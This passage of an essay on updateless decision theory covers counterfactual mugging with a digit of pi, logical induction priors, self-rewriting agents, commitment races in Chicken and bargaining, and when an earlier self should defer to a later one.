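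The old conflict therefore returns, now between two priors. Alice should keep going according to the prior she started with, but swerve according to the prior she now thinks she should have had. The authors answer that an earlier self that knows it may have overlooked something has reason to defer to a later self that has overlooked less. This is more convincing than asking it to defer to a self with different aims. But they list three circumstances in which an open-minded agent might still want to close its mind permanently. Staying open might take too much computing time, it might lead to beliefs or preferences the agent does not now endorse, or other agents might treat it differently because it is open-minded. Alice's normal driver is an example of the last.

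### A digit of pi instead of a coin

The coin in counterfactual mugging really could have landed heads. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth decimal digit of pi instead. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 if the digit had been odd. Omega says that the digit is odd and asks for the money.

Let e be the probability of an even digit from the agent's chosen standpoint. The policy of paying is worth e × $10,000 − (1 − e) × $100, and the policy of refusing is worth $0.

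| Standpoint | e | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before any attempt to compute the digit | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| After a nearly reliable calculation that gives "odd" | 0.005 | −$49.50 |
| After a proof that the digit is odd | 0 | −$100 |

The agent pays only if it decides from a standpoint before it calculated the digit. How early a standpoint is depends here on how little the agent had computed, regardless of the time. A fast computer might calculate the digit before it has observed anything, and an agent that knew all of mathematics from the start would never have favoured paying.

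One response is to bind the agent to a standpoint from before it had computed much. This requires probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent has neither proved nor disproved. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes one way to assign them, called logical induction. It treats each statement as a stock whose price on day n serves as its probability, and the prices improve as a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. An updateless agent could use the prices from some early day as its prior.

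But the prices of the first days can be almost anything, so Demski and colleagues call the prior of such an agent "terrible". If the agent happened to price an even digit at half a cent on the dollar, it would refuse Omega for no good reason, and it would be just as unreliable about more important mathematics. Demski and colleagues also have trouble saying what such an agent observes. When it thinks for longer, all its beliefs may shift, so its observation has to be the full list of those beliefs, and a sentence stating that list is much longer than any the agent has yet priced. They describe a repair by Sam Eisenstat that adds rules for such long sentences, but they only conjecture that it will lead to a workable updateless theory.

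Wei Dai, who proposed the updateless approach, recalls in the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that the approach looked more like a clear advance before anyone knew its problems would stay open for so long.

A reader of Demski's essay proposed another response, which is to be updateless about physical facts but learn mathematics in the ordinary way. Such an agent pays when Omega has tossed a coin and refuses when Omega has used a known digit. Kokotajlo doubts that physical and mathematical evidence are so distinct.

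The proposal may give up less than it seems to. Suppose Omega draws the position of the digit at random from a long list, and predicts how the agent responds to odd digits in general. Someone who knew every digit of pi, but not which position Omega would draw, would still think an odd digit about as likely as an even one, so the policy of paying would again be worth about $4,950. Favouring that policy requires ignorance of mathematics only when the position is fixed from the start. If Omega chose the position because the digit there is odd, no policy would have earned the $10,000.

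An agent that computes the digit also doesn't have to use it in every choice. If it expects a quiz show to ask about the digit, it can plan to compute it, give the right answer, and pay Omega anyway. This works only because the agent has foreseen both the quiz and Omega. Real agents can't foresee most of the uses of a fact, so they have to choose crude rules for whole classes of facts, and Soto's dilemma is hardest for them to avoid.

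### A limited agent that writes its own successor

An agent does not need to reconstruct its ignorant earlier self if that self can leave instructions. Suppose a program has one second of computing time now and will have a year of it later. It cannot compute the trillionth digit of pi in a second, so it assigns a probability of one half to the digit being even. If it expects Omega to examine its successor, it installs one that will pay even if it later computes the digit.

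A policy for difficult calculations assigns an act to each possible result. A single program that does the calculation and then performs the assigned act has the same effect, and any program can be described as such a policy. Choosing a policy before doing the calculation is therefore the same as choosing a successor. Whatever decision rule the limited agent uses, the successor it installs uses an updateless version of that rule, at least if the agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself.

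This makes updatelessness about mathematics much less mysterious, but it leaves open how the limited agent should choose. A causal agent would install Son-of-CDT, and an evidential agent would install something else. Each rule has its own updateless version, so the equivalence gives no reason to prefer one rule over another.

It also leaves open how much computing time the limited agent should have. An agent with too little time will have poor probabilities and may leave foolish instructions, while one with too much will already have computed facts it would have done better to disregard, such as the digit of pi. A theorist could treat computing time as an adjustable setting and try to prove that the agent does well on distant problems once the setting is high enough. Such a proof would show what an agent can achieve with the right setting, but not how to find that setting.

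Choosing a program for all later use takes far more knowledge than choosing a single act, and here the agent has only one second to think. We may therefore trust its other decisions without trusting its choice of successor. For agents that can correct their mistakes, it is reasonable to argue that if we trust their decisions, we should trust their choice of successor too, and that if we don't trust their decisions, we have a more urgent problem.

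A reader of Demski's essay gave another reason why the first agent's choice may differ from what its successor would choose on its own. A human programmer's decisions are probably correlated mostly with those of other evolved creatures, while a superintelligent program's decisions a thousand years later may be correlated mostly with those of other such programs. In that case, the programmer wouldn't want the program to act on correlations that the programmer doesn't share. Demski answered that any proof that an agent has no motive to rewrite itself must assume there are no such differences, and he agreed that this is a big assumption.

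### Racing to commit first

An early standpoint is also attractive when other agents respond to an agent's policy. Alice does well against a normal driver because he adapts to her policy, but he would rather she adapted to his. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their acts can get caught in a race to commit as soon as possible, with disastrous results if they commit too soon. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless both do it at once.

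Suppose each driver can commit before learning anything about the other and assigns probability q to the other yielding. With Alice's payoffs, committing is worth −10 × (1 − q) and yielding is worth −1, so a driver commits if q is above 90%. If both start with q at 95%, each expects to lose only 0.5, but both commit, crash and lose 10. With a little more thought, each might have realized that the other was reasoning in the same way. However, a driver who learns that the other has committed will yield, and an opponent who foresees this has more reason to commit, so each driver has a motive to avoid learning about the other.

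In such a race, committing first means committing before learning about the other agent, and even predicting what it will do can count as learning about it. The race therefore rewards the least informed standpoint, which is also the one most likely to be mistaken. An updateless agent in effect makes all its commitments at once, based on its prior, so two of them can crash even if both follow their plans. If several people were building such agents, each would have a reason to give their agent less time to think.

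Open-mindedness was meant to let an agent correct a hasty commitment. In the discussion of the proposal, Kokotajlo objected that the race would start again, with agents competing to commit to strange strategies because others who become aware of these strategies will revise their priors and give in. Macé and colleagues replied that the agent is no worse off than if it had known of such strategies from the start, and that others have an incentive to tell it only things it would have wanted to know. This is a good defence of open-mindedness as a standard for choosing, but in making it they concede that the race continues among fully aware agents.

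Agents can weaken the race by making early commitments unprofitable. Suppose two agents must agree on how to share $10, and one considers $5 each fair. If the other has committed to demanding $6, the first can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the other agent gains nothing by making it. Under this policy, the responder sometimes loses the $4 it could have had. If the two merely have different ideas of what is fair, they still reach a deal about five times in six.

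*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) suggests a similar rule for advanced artificial agents. Each side decides what share of a pie to claim before it examines the other side. If the claims overlap, each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share it meant to leave. It also destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which it ends up short of its own claim. Small disagreements therefore destroy little of the pie. If both claim 51%, for example, both end up with 47%. Large disagreements can still destroy much or all of it, since both end up with 20% if they claim 60%, and with nothing if they claim two-thirds.

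The essay originally argued that agents would have plenty of time to choose sensible claims, since they could avoid simulating each other until they had committed. A note added in April 2025 says this argument might have a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its rule and give in to anyone who committed without knowing about the exception. This would make no one more likely to commit, and it would save the agent from pointless fights. But agents that commit blindly would then benefit, as long as they don't know in advance that they will.

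*Math for AI safety* describes a more modest approach by Oesterheld and Conitzer, called "safe Pareto improvements". People who send agents to bargain for them may be able to change the agents' options and incentives beforehand so that none of these people ends up worse off, however the agents would have played. For example, they might make a failed negotiation less harmful. Such changes could reduce the damage from a race without settling who wins it.

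### When should an earlier self defer?

An agent cannot choose a standpoint simply by using its prior to judge which one is best. As Demski notes, whatever its prior, an agent expects that prior to lead to better decisions than any rival it can write out in full. But it can expect a later self's beliefs to be better than its current ones before it knows what they will be, just as a patient can trust a doctor's opinion before hearing it. So an earlier self normally has good reason to let the later self decide by its own beliefs.

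The exceptions are cases where deferring itself changes how others treat the agent. In these cases, as with Omega's trial tosses, the agent can safely use any facts the others take into account, and the same should hold for calculations. The agent loses nothing by choosing a late standpoint if the others take into account everything it has learned. The earlier standpoint has an advantage if they leave some of that out, or if a rival will commit as soon as it sees that the agent is willing to learn.

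How much weight to give that advantage depends on how often such cases occur and how poor the early prior is. Suppose that acting on an early prior gains $4,950 in each encounter like Omega's and costs an average of $10 in every other choice. Acting on it is worthwhile if more than about one choice in 500 is such an encounter. If the prior is bad enough to cost $1,000 in every other choice, the encounters would have to make up more than about one choice in six. These figures are illustrative, and any real estimate would also depend on the standpoint from which it is made, since an agent whose prior treats lizards as common would expect to meet many of them.
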